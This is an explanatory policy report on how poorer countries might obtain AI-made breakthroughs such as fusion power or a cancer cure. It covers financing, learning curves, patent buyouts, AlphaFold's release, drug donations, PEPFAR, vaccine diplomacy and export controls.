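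Turkey provided the site and promised to buy 70% of the electricity from the first two reactors and 30% from the other two, for 15 years per reactor, at an average of $123.50 per megawatt-hour (MWh). If the plant produces 35 million MWh a year, Turkey will pay about $2.2 billion a year while all four contracts run. Afterwards, Turkey gets 20% of the project company's net profit.

Under this arrangement, Turkey did not have to borrow $20 billion, and it pays nothing for electricity that Rosatom fails to deliver. That protection matters because Rosatom missed its 2023 target for starting the first reactor. But a country that buys a plant this way can also be caught up in the supplier's disputes with other countries, which partly caused the delay. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the German company Siemens Energy held back electrical equipment, and Rosatom had to order replacements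 from China. In January 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that US authorities had blocked $2 billion meant for the project.

The reactors are supposed to run for at least 60 years, four times as long as the electricity price is guaranteed. During that time, Turkey will depend on Rosatom for operation, specialised parts and, at least at first, fuel. Changing suppliers is possible but slow. Ukraine began testing American fuel in its Soviet-designed reactors in 2005 and stopped buying Russian fuel only in 2022.

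The buyer also has some leverage, because Rosatom cannot remove the reactors. If Russia threatened to shut them down, Turkey could try to take over the plant, and Russia would lose its income from it. Turkey also has other sources of electricity. Akkuyu should supply about a tenth of the country's electricity, which Turkey could replace at some cost. A small country that got half its electricity from one foreign-owned plant would be in a much weaker position, because it could not replace that much.

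The companies building the first private fusion plants plan to sell electricity from them. Commonwealth plans to own and operate its plant in Virginia, and Google has agreed to buy 200 MW of the output. Helion will sell electricity to Microsoft. These customers can accept a high price for early power. A poorer country could sign the same kind of contract, but the plant's owner would charge more if investors thought the country might not pay its bills.

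### Why free designs would not make fusion cheap

Most of the cost of fusion electricity would come from building the plant. If K is the construction cost per kilowatt of capacity, r is the interest rate and N is the number of years over which the owner repays the money, the yearly payment per kilowatt is:

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−N)

Suppose a fusion plant costs $8,000 per kilowatt to build. Nobody has built a commercial one, so this figure is only an illustration, but it falls between the roughly $4,200 implied by Akkuyu's original budget and the $15,000 or more that the newest US fission reactors cost. A plant that runs 85% of the time produces about 7.45 MWh per kilowatt each year. If the owner repays the construction cost over 30 years at 5% interest, the payments are $520 per kilowatt a year, or about $70 per MWh. At 12%, they rise to $993 a year, or about $133 per MWh.

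Governments and companies in poorer countries often pay the higher interest rate because lenders worry about default, inflation and changes of government. For a 400 MW plant costing $3.2 billion, that rate adds $189 million a year, or $5.7 billion over 30 years, which is more than the price of the plant.

The difference grows if the plant takes years to build, because interest accumulates before it can sell any electricity. If construction takes six years and spending is spread evenly, the cost would be about $81 per MWh at 5% and $191 at 12%. None of these figures includes staff, maintenance or replacement parts.

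Free designs would remove only a small part of this cost. If licence fees made up 5% of the construction cost, waiving them would reduce the price for a country borrowing at 12% from $133 to about $127 per MWh. The country would still pay 80% more than the $70 paid by a borrower at 5% who had paid the fees in full. For the price to fall to $70, construction costs would have to fall by almost half, to about $4,200 per kilowatt.

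Cheap finance could achieve far more. Russia is lending Egypt $25 billion for its El Dabaa fission plant at 3% interest. At that rate, the $8,000 plant would need only $55 per MWh to repay its capital. But Egypt must repay the loan even if the plant performs badly, so it carries risks that Turkey avoided at Akkuyu. In June 2025, the World Bank lifted its long-standing ban on financing nuclear power, which could eventually give countries another lender.

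### What late buyers gain

A country that cannot afford an early plant might get a cheaper one by waiting. Manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it. The standard formula for this learning curve is:

C(n) = C(1) × (1 − L)^(log₂ n)

C(1) is the cost of the first plant, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and L is the learning rate, the share by which cost falls each time the total number built doubles. At a learning rate of 10%, the second plant costs 10% less than the first, and the fourth costs 19% less. In the table, the first plant costs $8,000 per kilowatt. The last column shows how many plants the industry must build before someone who borrows at 12% can repay the capital at $70 per MWh.

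| Learning rate | 10th plant | 100th plant | 1,000th plant | Plants needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6,700 | $5,700 | $4,800 | About 6,200 |
| 10% | $5,600 | $4,000 | $2,800 | About 70 |
| 20% | $3,800 | $1,800 | $900 | About 8 |

The result depends heavily on the learning rate, which nobody knows for fusion. Solar panels have had a rate of about 20% or more for decades. The rate for fission has been much lower. Construction costs rose over time in the United States and France, though they fell in South Korea, which built similar reactors repeatedly. Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt argued in 2020 that learning rates are highest for simple, standardised products and low for complex ones that engineers must adapt to each site. A tokamak is extremely complex, so a rate near 20% would be surprising. The rate may be higher for parts that companies can make in a factory, such as magnets.

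At a 10% learning rate, late buyers would benefit greatly from what richer countries had already spent, but they might have to wait a long time. The world took about fifteen years after the first fission power station opened to build around 80 reactors. Learning would also slow if the United States and China developed separate industries that shared nothing. If each built half the plants, each would be one doubling behind a shared industry, and at that rate its plants would cost 11% more.

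### Learning to build plants

South Korea shows how a country can go from buying reactors to selling them. It bought its first, which began operating in 1978, as a finished plant from the US company Westinghouse. In 1987 it signed contracts with another US company, Combustion Engineering, that included the transfer of design technology. Korean engineers worked alongside the Americans on two reactors that opened in the mid-1990s, and Korean companies took over more of the work on later ones. In 2009, South Korea won a contract to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

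That was 31 years after its first reactor started. Westinghouse, which had acquired Combustion Engineering's nuclear business, argued that South Korea still needed its consent to export the design. Westinghouse and the Korean side settled in January 2025. South Korean media reported that the settlement requires the Korean side to pay $175 million in licence fees and buy $650 million of goods and services from Westinghouse for every reactor it exports.

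A fusion licence would need years of joint work, unlike Gilead's one-time transfer of know-how for making hepatitis C drugs. It would be of little use to a country without companies that could make large vacuum vessels, precision steelwork and powerful electrical equipment.

Some countries are trying to get this experience early. In 2025, a group of twelve Japanese companies led by Mitsui and Mitsubishi invested in Commonwealth, partly to learn from the construction and operation of its Virginia plant. Few companies in poor countries could afford such a stake. AI might reduce the investors' advantage by helping other engineers work out manufacturing processes on their own, but nobody has yet shown that it can replace decades of practice in building a reactor.

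### How solar panels spread

Solar panels reached poorer countries mainly because they became cheap. Bell Labs in the United States demonstrated the first practical silicon cell in 1954. Subsidies in Japan, Germany and elsewhere later created a large market, and Chinese companies built the factories to supply it. Arnaud de la Tour, Matthieu Glachant and Yann Ménière found in 2011 that the Chinese companies got much of the technology by buying production equipment from abroad and hiring skilled Chinese people who had studied or worked overseas.

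Pakistan imported about 17,000 MW of solar panels in 2024, according to the energy research group Ember. At roughly 11 cents per watt, they would have cost about $2 billion. Pakistan continued to import heavily in 2025, and solar supplied about a quarter of its utilities' electricity in the first four months of that year. African countries imported about 15,000 MW of panels from China in the year to June 2025, 60% more than the year before. Ember calculated that the panels Sierra Leone imported in one year could, once installed, generate 61% as much electricity as the country did in 2023.

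If the solar panels Pakistan imported in 2024 averaged 18% of their maximum output, they would generate as much electricity in a year as nine fusion plants the size of ARC. At $8,000 per kilowatt, the nine plants would cost $29 billion. This comparison overstates solar's advantage, because panels also need mounts, wiring and inverters, and they generate no power at night. Import figures also don't show how many panels have been installed. Even so, fusion would have to become much cheaper, or provide reliable power that solar panels with batteries could not, before many poor countries chose it.

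Solar also partly avoids the problem of expensive borrowing, because a family or factory can buy a few panels without a government loan. Buyers can't try out part of a tokamak before paying for the whole machine. In Nigeria, Ember estimated, the money saved on diesel could repay the cost of a panel within six months. Over that time, even 12% annual interest adds only about 6% to the cost.

Buyers depend on China for new solar panels, and prices can change. For example, China ended its tax rebate on panel exports in April 2026. But installed panels work for decades without the manufacturer's help, whereas a fusion plant would need specialised parts throughout its life.

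Selling a technology cheaply doesn't benefit everyone equally. In Pakistan, richer households and businesses bought solar panels and used less electricity from the grid. Utilities then had to spread their fixed costs over fewer sales, which raised prices for people who could not afford panels. A fusion plant that served the whole grid could be fairer in this respect, if the country could pay for it.

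### What a receiving country needs

Even a free fusion plant would be useless to a country whose grid was too small for it. If a large plant stops suddenly, the other power stations have to make up the loss within seconds. Engineers therefore try to keep any single generator below about 10% of a grid's capacity. By that rule, a 400 MW plant needs a grid of at least 4,000 MW. Kenya's peak demand is only about 2,400 MW, and many African countries use far less. These countries could connect their grids and share a plant, but they would need new power lines and a reliable agreement with their neighbours. A smaller machine, such as the 50 MW plant that Helion has promised Microsoft, would suit them better if it worked.

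The country also needs a regulator. The International Atomic Energy Agency expects a country to take 10 to 15 years to prepare for and build its first fission plant. Fusion should take less preparation, because a fusion reactor cannot melt down and does not produce spent uranium fuel. The American approach would be relatively easy to copy, since most governments already license radioactive materials in hospitals. Regulators would still have to control tritium, which is radioactive and leaks easily, and deal with reactor parts that neutrons have made radioactive.

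Fuel is a less familiar problem. Deuterium comes from water, but tritium is very rare in nature and half of any stock decays in about 12 years. Civilian stocks, mostly from Canadian fission reactors, total roughly 25–30 kilograms. A reactor producing 1,000 MW of fusion heat would burn that in about six months. Designers plan to surround the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it, but nobody has demonstrated this at the scale of a power plant. If it works, a country would need a foreign supplier only for its first load of tritium. That load may be hard to get, because tritium's use in nuclear weapons makes it subject to export controls. Helion's design needs no tritium supply because it uses deuterium and helium-3, a rare form of helium that the company plans to make in its own machines.

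A plant also needs people who can run and repair it. Turkey had operated research reactors since the 1960s, with early help from the US Atoms for Peace programme, but it still sent hundreds of students to Russia to train for Akkuyu. Most poor countries have no comparable group of plasma physicists or specialists in superconducting magnets. China's offer of access to its machines could help these countries more through training than through discoveries, and they could accept it long before anyone has a plant to sell.

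## Giving a breakthrough away

Licences and falling prices can help poorer countries get a breakthrough, but somebody there still has to pay for it. A gift shifts some or all of that cost to the giver. An owner or a government can release the knowledge for anyone to use, donate the finished product, or give other countries the money to buy it.

In the earlier pricing example, a cure costs $500 to make, and ten million patients in a poor country could each pay $1,000. If the company released the formula there, it would give up at most $5 billion in profit, but patients would still pay other manufacturers about $500 each. If it donated the pills instead, it would give up the same profit and spend another $5 billion making them. A foreign donor that bought the treatment for every patient at $1,000 each would spend $10 billion, half of which would be the company's profit.

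Nobody can take back a formula once it is public, whereas a donor can stop sending pills or money at any time.

### The daguerreotype

By 1837 Louis Daguerre, a painter and showman in Paris, had found a way to make a camera's image permanent on a metal plate, building on work with his late partner, Nicéphore Niépce. Kremer (1998), in *Patent Buyouts*, reports that Daguerre offered the instructions to a single buyer for 200,000 francs, or to at least 100 subscribers for 1,000 francs each. Nobody bought them, so the astronomer and politician François Arago pressed the French government to buy them.

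In June 1839 the interior minister, Duchatel, argued in *Bill Presented to the Chamber of Deputies, France* that no patent could protect the daguerreotype process, because anyone who learned it could use it. It would either belong to everyone or stay secret, and the secret might die with its inventors. He proposed yearly pensions of 6,000 francs for Daguerre and 4,000 for Niépce's son. He also told the deputies that they would never let a foreign power have the glory of making such a gift.

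France published the daguerreotype process on August 19, 1839. Five days earlier, a patent agent had obtained an English patent for Daguerre and Niépce's son (Pritchard, 2020, *Protecting and Exploiting Photography Through Intellectual Property in the Long Nineteenth-Century Britain*). That made the United Kingdom the only place where photographers needed a licence (Intellectual Property Office, 2025, *A snapshot of innovation*). Richard Beard, who held the English rights, sold licences area by area and sometimes also took a royalty on each portrait.

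In *Inventing Prizes*, Khan (2015) regards Daguerre's English patent as a breach of his bargain with France, because France had meant to buy the discovery for the whole world. In March 1840, Daguerre offered to sell the patent to the British government so that the public could use the process freely, but the government declined the next day.

Elsewhere the process spread quickly. Within months, Daguerre's manual was available in a dozen languages, and other inventors were improving the lenses and chemistry. Kremer thinks free access probably helped, although he has no evidence of how fast a patented version would have spread. He also thinks the gift may have drawn people to the less promising technology. William Fox Talbot had patented a rival English process that made prints from negatives, as later photography did, and its high fees may have driven photographers towards Daguerre's free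 one.

The English patent matters for a modern cure because patents are still national. A government that wants to give a cure to the world has to buy the rights in every country where the owner holds them. Otherwise the owner can take the government's money and keep charging patients elsewhere.

### Buying a patent at auction

Kremer, an economist, proposed that governments regularly buy patents and release them to the public. His model was what he took to be France's purchase of the daguerreotype patent, but Khan searched the records and found that Daguerre never had a French patent. France had bought the secret of his process, at a price that resulted from political lobbying. This weakens Kremer's example more than his proposal, which aims to keep politicians from setting the price.

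Suppose an AI company owns the patent on an approved cancer pill. The government asks drug companies for sealed bids on it, and the three highest are $10 billion, $9 billion and $8 billion. Kremer would base the price on the third-highest bid, so that the owner would have to bribe three companies to inflate it. If the third-highest bid in past auctions was usually 80% of the highest, the government would divide $8 billion by 0.8 and value the patent at $10 billion.

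The government then adds a mark-up, because an invention is usually worth more to society than its owner can earn from it. Kremer estimates, based on studies of the returns to research, that it is worth at least twice as much. The government therefore offers $20 billion, which the owner can accept or refuse.

If the owner accepts, the government draws lots. Nine times out of ten, say, it releases the patent and any manufacturer can make the pill. Otherwise, the highest bidder has to buy the patent for the second-highest bid, $9 billion, and can then sell the pill without competition. The government would spend $19.1 billion on average.

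Selling a patent occasionally gives companies a reason to bid what they think it is worth. If the government released every patent, bidders would lose nothing by bidding carelessly or dishonestly. Because the winner pays the second-highest bid, a company that bids too low doesn't reduce the price it would pay, and it risks missing a patent it could have bought for less than it thinks the patent is worth. If it bids too high, it may have to buy the patent at a loss.

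An owner could still bribe bidders to bid high, since the bidders would rarely have to pay what they bid. Kremer's plan would forbid owners from buying their patents back, and could cap the payment to the owner based on the drug's sales. *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* develops the idea of using sales to set the payment, taking into account that owners might inflate their sales to get more money.

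The inventor also needs protection from the government that buys the invention. South Carolina agreed in 1802 to buy the rights to Eli Whitney's cotton gin for $50,000. The next year it stopped paying, sued to recover what it had already paid, and had him arrested. A government could treat the owner of a breakthrough the same way, so the owner would be wise to insist on the whole $20 billion up front.

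#### Using a buyout for an AI-made cure

A rich state could save a lot of money by buying the rights for poorer countries only. In the pricing example, the company can earn $5 billion in the poor country and $49.5 billion in the rich one, so buying the rights at twice their value would cost $10 billion for the poor country and $99 billion for the rich one. Customs officers would still have to keep the cheap copies out of the rich country, as they do with tiered pricing.

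Cancer treatments would complicate the auction because many drugs compete with each other or work in combination. Once one drug is free to copy, a rival's patent may be worth very little. Kremer would let the rival's owner put its patent into the same draw, so that the government either released both or sold both. The government would buy drugs that work together as a set, to avoid paying for the same benefit twice.

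Bidders would also offer less for an AI-designed drug if they feared that a court would cancel the patent for lack of a human inventor. A patent does not include know-how, and Kremer recommends starting with drugs that are easy to manufacture, so a cancer pill would be a much better candidate than a cell therapy. A buyout would achieve little for fusion, because licence fees would probably be a small part of the cost of a plant.

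No government appears to have run such an auction. Khan's history of prizes gives some reason for caution, since French inventors often won rewards by cultivating officials. An auction would limit officials' influence over the price, but somebody would still have to choose which patents to buy. The government would at least pay only for drugs that exist, whereas a French prize of 100,000 francs for a cholera cure attracted many useless entries and was still largely unspent well into the twentieth century.

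### AlphaFold

The best-known AI breakthrough to be given away so far is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In July 2021, DeepMind published the method and code of AlphaFold 2 and worked with the European Bioinformatics Institute to open a database of predicted shapes that companies and universities can both use freely. A year later the database held more than 200 million shapes, covering nearly every known protein.

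By late 2025, DeepMind counted more than 3 million AlphaFold users in over 190 countries, with about a third of the users in low- and middle-income countries. That is unusually wide access, but the count doesn't show how many users could afford the laboratory work needed to turn a protein's shape into a drug. Giving AlphaFold away also brought DeepMind great prestige. Two of its scientists, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

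DeepMind was less generous with AlphaFold 3, which it developed with its sister company, Isomorphic Labs. The new model also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs, so it is worth much more to a drug developer. DeepMind described the model in *Nature* in May 2024 but withheld the code, offering a website with a daily limit and a ban on commercial use. More than a thousand scientists protested. In November, DeepMind released the code, but it gave the model's weights, the numbers set during training, only to academics who applied for them.

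Isomorphic could meanwhile use the model commercially. In January 2024 it had announced partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis that brought it $82.5 million upfront and could bring nearly $3 billion more if the projects succeed. In February 2026, Isomorphic announced a more accurate system and kept its workings secret.

AlphaFold 3's restrictions had less effect than DeepMind might have expected, because the paper explained the method and other groups built similar models within months. One of these, MIT's Boltz-1, was also free for companies to use. Isomorphic's 2026 system may be harder to match because rivals have no paper to work from.

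DeepMind gave away a research tool that was far from being a product, then became more guarded as its work got closer to one. The matrix multiplication method that OpenAI released in October 2026 was also far from being a product. Both cases suggest that, of the medical advances AI produces, companies are least likely to give away the drugs themselves.

### Donating the product

In 1987 the US drug company Merck promised to donate as much ivermectin as people needed to treat river blindness, for as long as they needed it. Blackflies spread the parasitic worm that causes the disease, and the worm's larvae cause severe itching and can cause blindness. Merck had looked for a government or agency to buy the drug and found none. It could afford the gift partly because ivermectin was already a bestselling treatment for livestock, so sales to farmers in rich countries had in effect covered the fixed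 cost.

The length of the promise mattered because people have to take ivermectin at least once a year for many years. The drug kills the larvae but not the adult worms, which can live for more than ten years.

Someone also had to distribute the free pills. In the 1990s, the World Bank and other donors began financing a programme in which African villages chose their own distributors. A distributor measures each person's height with a marked stick and hands out the matching number of tablets. Almost everyone in the village takes them, so nobody needs an individual diagnosis.

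WHO has since confirmed that Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Guatemala and Niger have eliminated the disease. In Niger, the donation was only part of the reason, because years of spraying against blackflies also helped.

Even this simple programme is harder to run where people need a test first. In parts of central Africa, many people carry another worm, *Loa loa*, and ivermectin can cause dangerous brain reactions in those with heavy infections. Health workers there have to find these people beforehand or leave the area untreated.

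#### What this means for cancer

Most cancer drugs require a diagnosis for every patient. Since the early 2000s, Novartis has donated its leukaemia pill imatinib to tens of thousands of patients in about 80 countries, most of them poor. Each patient needs a genetic test to confirm the right type of leukaemia, then a doctor who can monitor the treatment for years. Novartis has shown that a company can donate a cancer pill on a large scale, but the programme can help only people who reach a hospital that offers the test and monitoring.

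In a 2017 WHO survey, only 26% of low-income countries said their public health services generally offered pathology, the laboratory work that identifies a cancer from a tissue sample.

Suppose 1,000 people in a poor country have a cancer that a new pill can cure. If 40% are diagnosed in time, 60% of those reach a suitable hospital and 80% of those finish the treatment, a free pill will cure 192 people. If only half of those 192 could have paid for the pill, donating it doubles the number cured from 96. Diagnosing 80% in time instead of 40% would double it again, to 384. Once the drug is free, a donor may therefore do more good by paying for scans and laboratories than by sending more pills.

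A vaccine that prevents cancer would be much easier to give away. In 2011, Merck gave Rwanda free vaccines against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Health workers did not have to find out who was ill. They gave the vaccines in schools and reached about 93% of the eligible girls in the first year.

### Donated vaccines that came late

During the COVID-19 pandemic, every country wanted vaccines at once. In 2020, WHO and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX to buy vaccines for the world and use donors' money to supply poorer countries. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but had delivered fewer than one billion by then. Its total was still only close to two billion when it closed at the end of 2023.

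Richer countries had signed contracts with manufacturers before COVAX had much money, and some had ordered enough to vaccinate their populations several times over. COVAX also relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in early 2021, the government stopped most vaccine exports, and COVAX did not receive Indian doses again until November.

Rich countries later donated much of their surplus of COVID-19 vaccines, often just before the doses expired. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, said poorer countries had refused more than 100 million doses in December 2021 alone, mainly because they had too little time left to use them. Nigeria destroyed about a million expired doses that month. The Democratic Republic of Congo had earlier sent back 1.3 million of its 1.7 million doses because it couldn't distribute them in time.

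Countries that could pay had some of the same problems. The Polish think tank PISM reported that some Latin American governments lacked cold storage and lost time negotiating with manufacturers. Argentina and Peru, for example, objected to how much legal protection Pfizer wanted.

Gavi credits COVAX with preventing about 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries. That figure depends on a modelled estimate of how many people would have died without it. Many of the doses would have saved more lives if they had arrived a year earlier.

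Demand for a cancer cure is unlikely to fade before doses expire, as it can in an epidemic, but factories might take years to make enough. If donors gave away only their leftovers, poorer countries would again come last. The owner could avoid this by setting aside a share of every batch from the start, which is the approach the WHO Pandemic Agreement takes to pandemic products.

### Paying for others to buy it

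The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) is the largest programme of this kind. President George W. Bush started it in 2003, when HIV drugs were keeping people in rich countries alive but few Africans could get them. PEPFAR pays for clinics, staff and tests as well as drugs. At first it bought mostly brand-name drugs, but it switched to generics after the FDA began approving them for the programme, so the same money could treat many more people.

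The advocacy group Foreign Policy for America's *Global Health* credits PEPFAR with saving more than 26 million lives. Such totals come from models that estimate how many people would have died without the programme. A 2012 study by Eran Bendavid and colleagues at Stanford University also provides direct evidence of a large effect. It found that adults in the African countries PEPFAR focused on had about 16% lower odds of dying than adults elsewhere in Africa, after allowing for other differences.

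The United States has spent more than $110 billion on PEPFAR, or about $4,200 for each of the 26 million lives it is credited with saving. If the true number were half that, the cost would be about $8,500 per life, still very little by the standards of rich countries' health services.

PEPFAR has always come with conditions. Congress originally required a third of the prevention money to go to programmes promoting abstinence and fidelity, and required funded organisations to oppose prostitution. But losing the money turned out to be the greatest risk for recipients.

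The Trump administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025 and that July closed the US Agency for International Development, which had delivered much of it. The administration cut annual global health spending by nearly 70%, according to Think Global Health's *The New America First Global Health Strategy*. Politis' *A Year After USAID's Closure, Americans Still Back Foreign Aid* reports two estimates of the resulting deaths. The epidemiologist Brooke Nichols estimated roughly 600,000, and the Center for Global Development estimated 500,000 to 1 million in 2025. Both estimates cover much more than HIV, and researchers calculated them from the cuts rather than by counting deaths.

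#### The conditions since September 2025

The U.S. State Department's *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025) promises to continue giving, but in a way that "directly benefits the American people", and to help export American health products. The United States would sign a multi-year agreement with each government, and most countries would be paying for their own programmes by the end of it. Collins reports in *America First* that officials wanted agreements with most or all of 71 countries by the end of 2025.

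The governments must contribute their own money and meet benchmarks before they receive later US payments, according to 76 Crimes' *HIV services cut back in America's new global health strategy*. A good argument for this is that a country that pays for its own HIV drugs would be hurt less by the next US funding cut. But a government that misses a benchmark because it is poor could lose money just when its patients most need it.

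Working through governments also leaves some people out. Brookings' *The new America First Global Health Strategy could erode years of progress* describes how PEPFAR had funded local organisations to reach vulnerable groups. The Bush Center's *The America First Global Health Strategy is a step in the right direction* warns that agreements with governments do not suit countries at war or under authoritarian rule.

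Kenya signed the first agreement in December 2025. The United States offered up to $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya promised to raise its health spending by $850 million. A week later, a Kenyan court suspended the part on sharing health data. US officials linked a package for Zambia to cooperation on mining. KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* notes that most of the agreements cover HIV but that little information is available on their activities and funding.

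Zimbabwe broke off its negotiations in February 2026. Its government objected that it would have to share biological samples and data for years with no guarantee of access to the medicines that might come from them. Companies that use AI to find drugs also want such data, so a country could help produce a cure and still have to buy it.

A programme like PEPFAR for a cancer cure would be expensive but might not last as long. Buying the cure for all ten million patients in the pricing example would cost $10 billion, roughly twice what the United States spent directly on HIV in other countries in a typical year before the cuts. But each patient would need the cure only once, while people with HIV need drugs for life, so after paying for the people already ill, the donor would have to cover only new cases.

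### What givers gain

Governments often give aid partly to improve their standing abroad, and HIV aid seems to have this effect. Between 2007 and 2011, an average of 68% of people in countries that received HIV aid through the US program PEPFAR approved of US leadership, compared with 46% worldwide, according to BPC Action's *The Case for Strategic Health Diplomacy*. But the United States may have given more to countries that already liked it.

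*Doing Well by Doing Good* (Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Wood, 2014) deals with this problem by using the severity of each country's HIV epidemic. Countries with more HIV received more PEPFAR money for reasons unrelated to their opinion of the United States. The paper tests whether approval rose with the part of the aid that HIV could explain. This method works if the epidemic affects opinions of the United States only through the aid, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

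Goldsmith and colleagues found that doubling PEPFAR aid raised the ratio of approval to disapproval of the United States by 20%, according to Good Authority's *Ending US foreign aid hurts far more than aid programs*. In a country where 60% approved and 40% disapproved, the ratio would rise from 1.5 to 1.8, so about 64% would approve. They think aid has this effect when it is targeted, sustained, effective and visible. PEPFAR was all of these, and the US government put its name on the work.

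Health aid may also improve a donor's image more than other kinds of aid. Stanford University's *Foreign Health Aid Bolsters America’s ‘Soft Power'* describes a study of 45 low- and middle-income countries from 2002 to 2016. Each additional $100 million in US health aid was associated with a rise of nearly six percentage points in the chance that someone had a "very favorable" opinion of the United States. Aid for infrastructure, governance, humanitarian relief or the military had no such association. The study did not use a method like Goldsmith and colleagues', so countries that were already friendlier may have received more health aid.

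For *Vaccine Diplomacy* (2023), Barham, Daly and colleagues surveyed people online in six Latin American countries in January 2021, before mass vaccination, and again in May and June. People came to trust the government of the country they believed had developed their vaccine more than they trusted other foreign governments. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, or seven percentage points in the share who trusted that government.

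They also ran an experiment with about 1,650 people. A random half learned how many of their country's vaccines had come from China, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Learning that a country had supplied the most doses rather than the fewest raised the share who trusted its government by 12 percentage points. Many respondents became more cynical about suppliers' motives, but more of them also thought the suppliers were trying to stop the pandemic.

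The experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of people who received different vaccines, because the researchers chose at random who got the information. Neither result necessarily applies to everyone, because the researchers kept only people who were hesitant about vaccination in January, and this group was older and better educated than the general population. The second survey came within a few months of vaccination, so the effect may have faded since.

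Gifts do not always create goodwill. Barham and colleagues cite research in six African countries, which found that Chinese aid projects made people like China less.

A country can also earn goodwill by selling. China gained the most trust in the Latin American surveys, yet it sold most of the doses it sent to the region, according to the German think tank DGAP. By the end of 2021, China had donated only five million doses there, compared with 53 million from the United States. The surveys ended in June, before most of the rich countries' donations arrived. So a government that wanted to improve its image with a new cure might gain more by selling it early than by donating it later.

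## Withholding a breakthrough through export controls and sanctions

A government that could win goodwill by sharing a breakthrough may still want to keep it from a rival. Export controls require a licence to export particular goods, software or knowledge. Sanctions forbid almost all dealings with particular countries, companies or people.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most American export controls. If a US company wants to send a machine on the control list to Egypt, BIS looks at the machine, the buyer and the intended use, and can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. The Egyptian buyer may then need another US licence to resell the machine to Iran. Explaining a controlled process to a foreign engineer in Boston can also count as an export. But the rules generally exempt published information, so they do little to withhold a drug once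 its formula is public.

The Treasury Department runs US sanctions. The strictest sanctions ban nearly all trade with a country, and the United States can also punish foreign banks that deal with the target. Medicines are usually exempt. Since 2000, US law has generally required the president to get Congress's approval before using new sanctions to cut off medical supplies. Exporters can sell most medicines to Iran under a standing permission, without applying for each sale.

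The exemption is narrower for Cuba. A 1992 law lets Americans sell medicines there if the US government can verify how Cubans use them, but it lets officials block any export that Cuba could use to make biotechnology products. Cuba can therefore buy an American cancer drug more easily than the equipment to make one.

### Where a cancer cure would fall

Most countries could import a finished cancer pill without US government permission. The means of making a more complicated cure are more likely to need a licence. Companies make antibodies, for example, in large tanks called fermenters, which could also grow germs for weapons. The Australia Group, in which more than 40 governments coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons, has many fermenters that hold 20 litres or more on its control list.

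US export controls have also begun to cover research equipment. In 2018, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named biotechnology as one of fourteen categories of emerging technology that might need controls (BIS, 2022). In January 2025, it restricted exports of certain advanced instruments for analysing cells and proteins, partly because their data could help train AI to design biological materials.

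Genetic data can be harder to send abroad than drugs. Since April 2025, US rules have restricted giving Chinese companies access to the genomes of more than 100 Americans, with exemptions for some clinical research. If a Chinese company invented a personalised cancer vaccine, American hospitals might be allowed to buy it but not to send the genetic data needed to make each dose. China also restricts the export of its citizens' genetic data.

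In October 2026, China proposed banning or restricting exports of several medical technologies. *China looks to ban foreign acquisitions of critical biopharma platforms* (Liu, 2026) reports that the draft covers methods for cell and gene therapy and for siRNA, a type of drug that silences genes. Under such rules, a foreign patient might still be able to buy a Chinese gene therapy, but a foreign manufacturer could not buy the technology behind it.

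### Where a fusion plant would fall

US export controls on fusion reactors are surprisingly loose. The Energy Department's controls on nuclear assistance exclude the reactor itself but cover systems that separate the different forms of hydrogen, according to a presentation by ARPA-E (2021), the department's advanced research agency. Fusion equipment generally falls under the Commerce Department's rules for commercial and dual-use goods. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains that this is because fusion machines do not use or produce the nuclear materials that international inspectors monitor. The nuclear regulator's proposed rules for fusion plants would leave these export controls unchanged, according to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini.

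Export controls on fusion fuel are tighter. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members include the United States, Russia and China, has tritium on its export control list because it can make nuclear weapons more powerful. The list exempts devices containing less than 40 curies of tritium, or about four milligrams, but a fusion power plant could need a kilogram or more to start up. The list also includes lithium enriched in lithium-6, which many designs would use to make more tritium, and helium-3, which Helion plans to use as fuel.

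A supplier needs a licence to export these materials. It would probably get one for a plant in Japan but not for a plant in Iran. It might get one for a plant in a country such as Kenya if that country promised to allow inspections. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) examines two further risks: that a plant's neutrons could turn other materials into fuel for nuclear bombs, and that research on laser fusion could help weapons designers. It considers whether governments should manage these risks through export controls instead of extending nuclear treaties to fusion.

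Other countries can restrict supplies to American fusion companies too. In April 2025, China began requiring licences to export several rare earths, including yttrium and gadolinium. Much of the superconducting tape for powerful magnets like those in SPARC, Commonwealth's test reactor, contains one or the other. The tape needs only a thin layer of it, so a company could stockpile enough for some time.

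The rules on reactors may also tighten if fusion starts to work. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a US think tank, notes that China, in its latest five-year plan, puts fusion third among the emerging technologies it wants to develop. Many US politicians treated chips as ordinary commercial goods until they came to see chips as central to competition with China.

### When companies refuse permitted trade

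Exempting medicine from sanctions works only if someone will ship it, insure it and handle the payment. Banks often refuse because the fees are small and the penalties for breaking sanctions can be huge. In 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay nearly $9 billion over payments involving Sudan, Iran and Cuba. If a bank earned $5,000 from a medicine shipment, even a one-in-a-million chance of such a fine would cost it about $9,000 on average. BNP had deliberately hidden payments, so an honest bank would risk much less, but it would still have to pay staff to check the buyer.

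Suppliers make similar calculations. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, it exempted humanitarian goods. The Swedish company Mölnlycke still stopped supplying Iran with special dressings for people with epidermolysis bullosa, a genetic disease that makes skin blister and tear.

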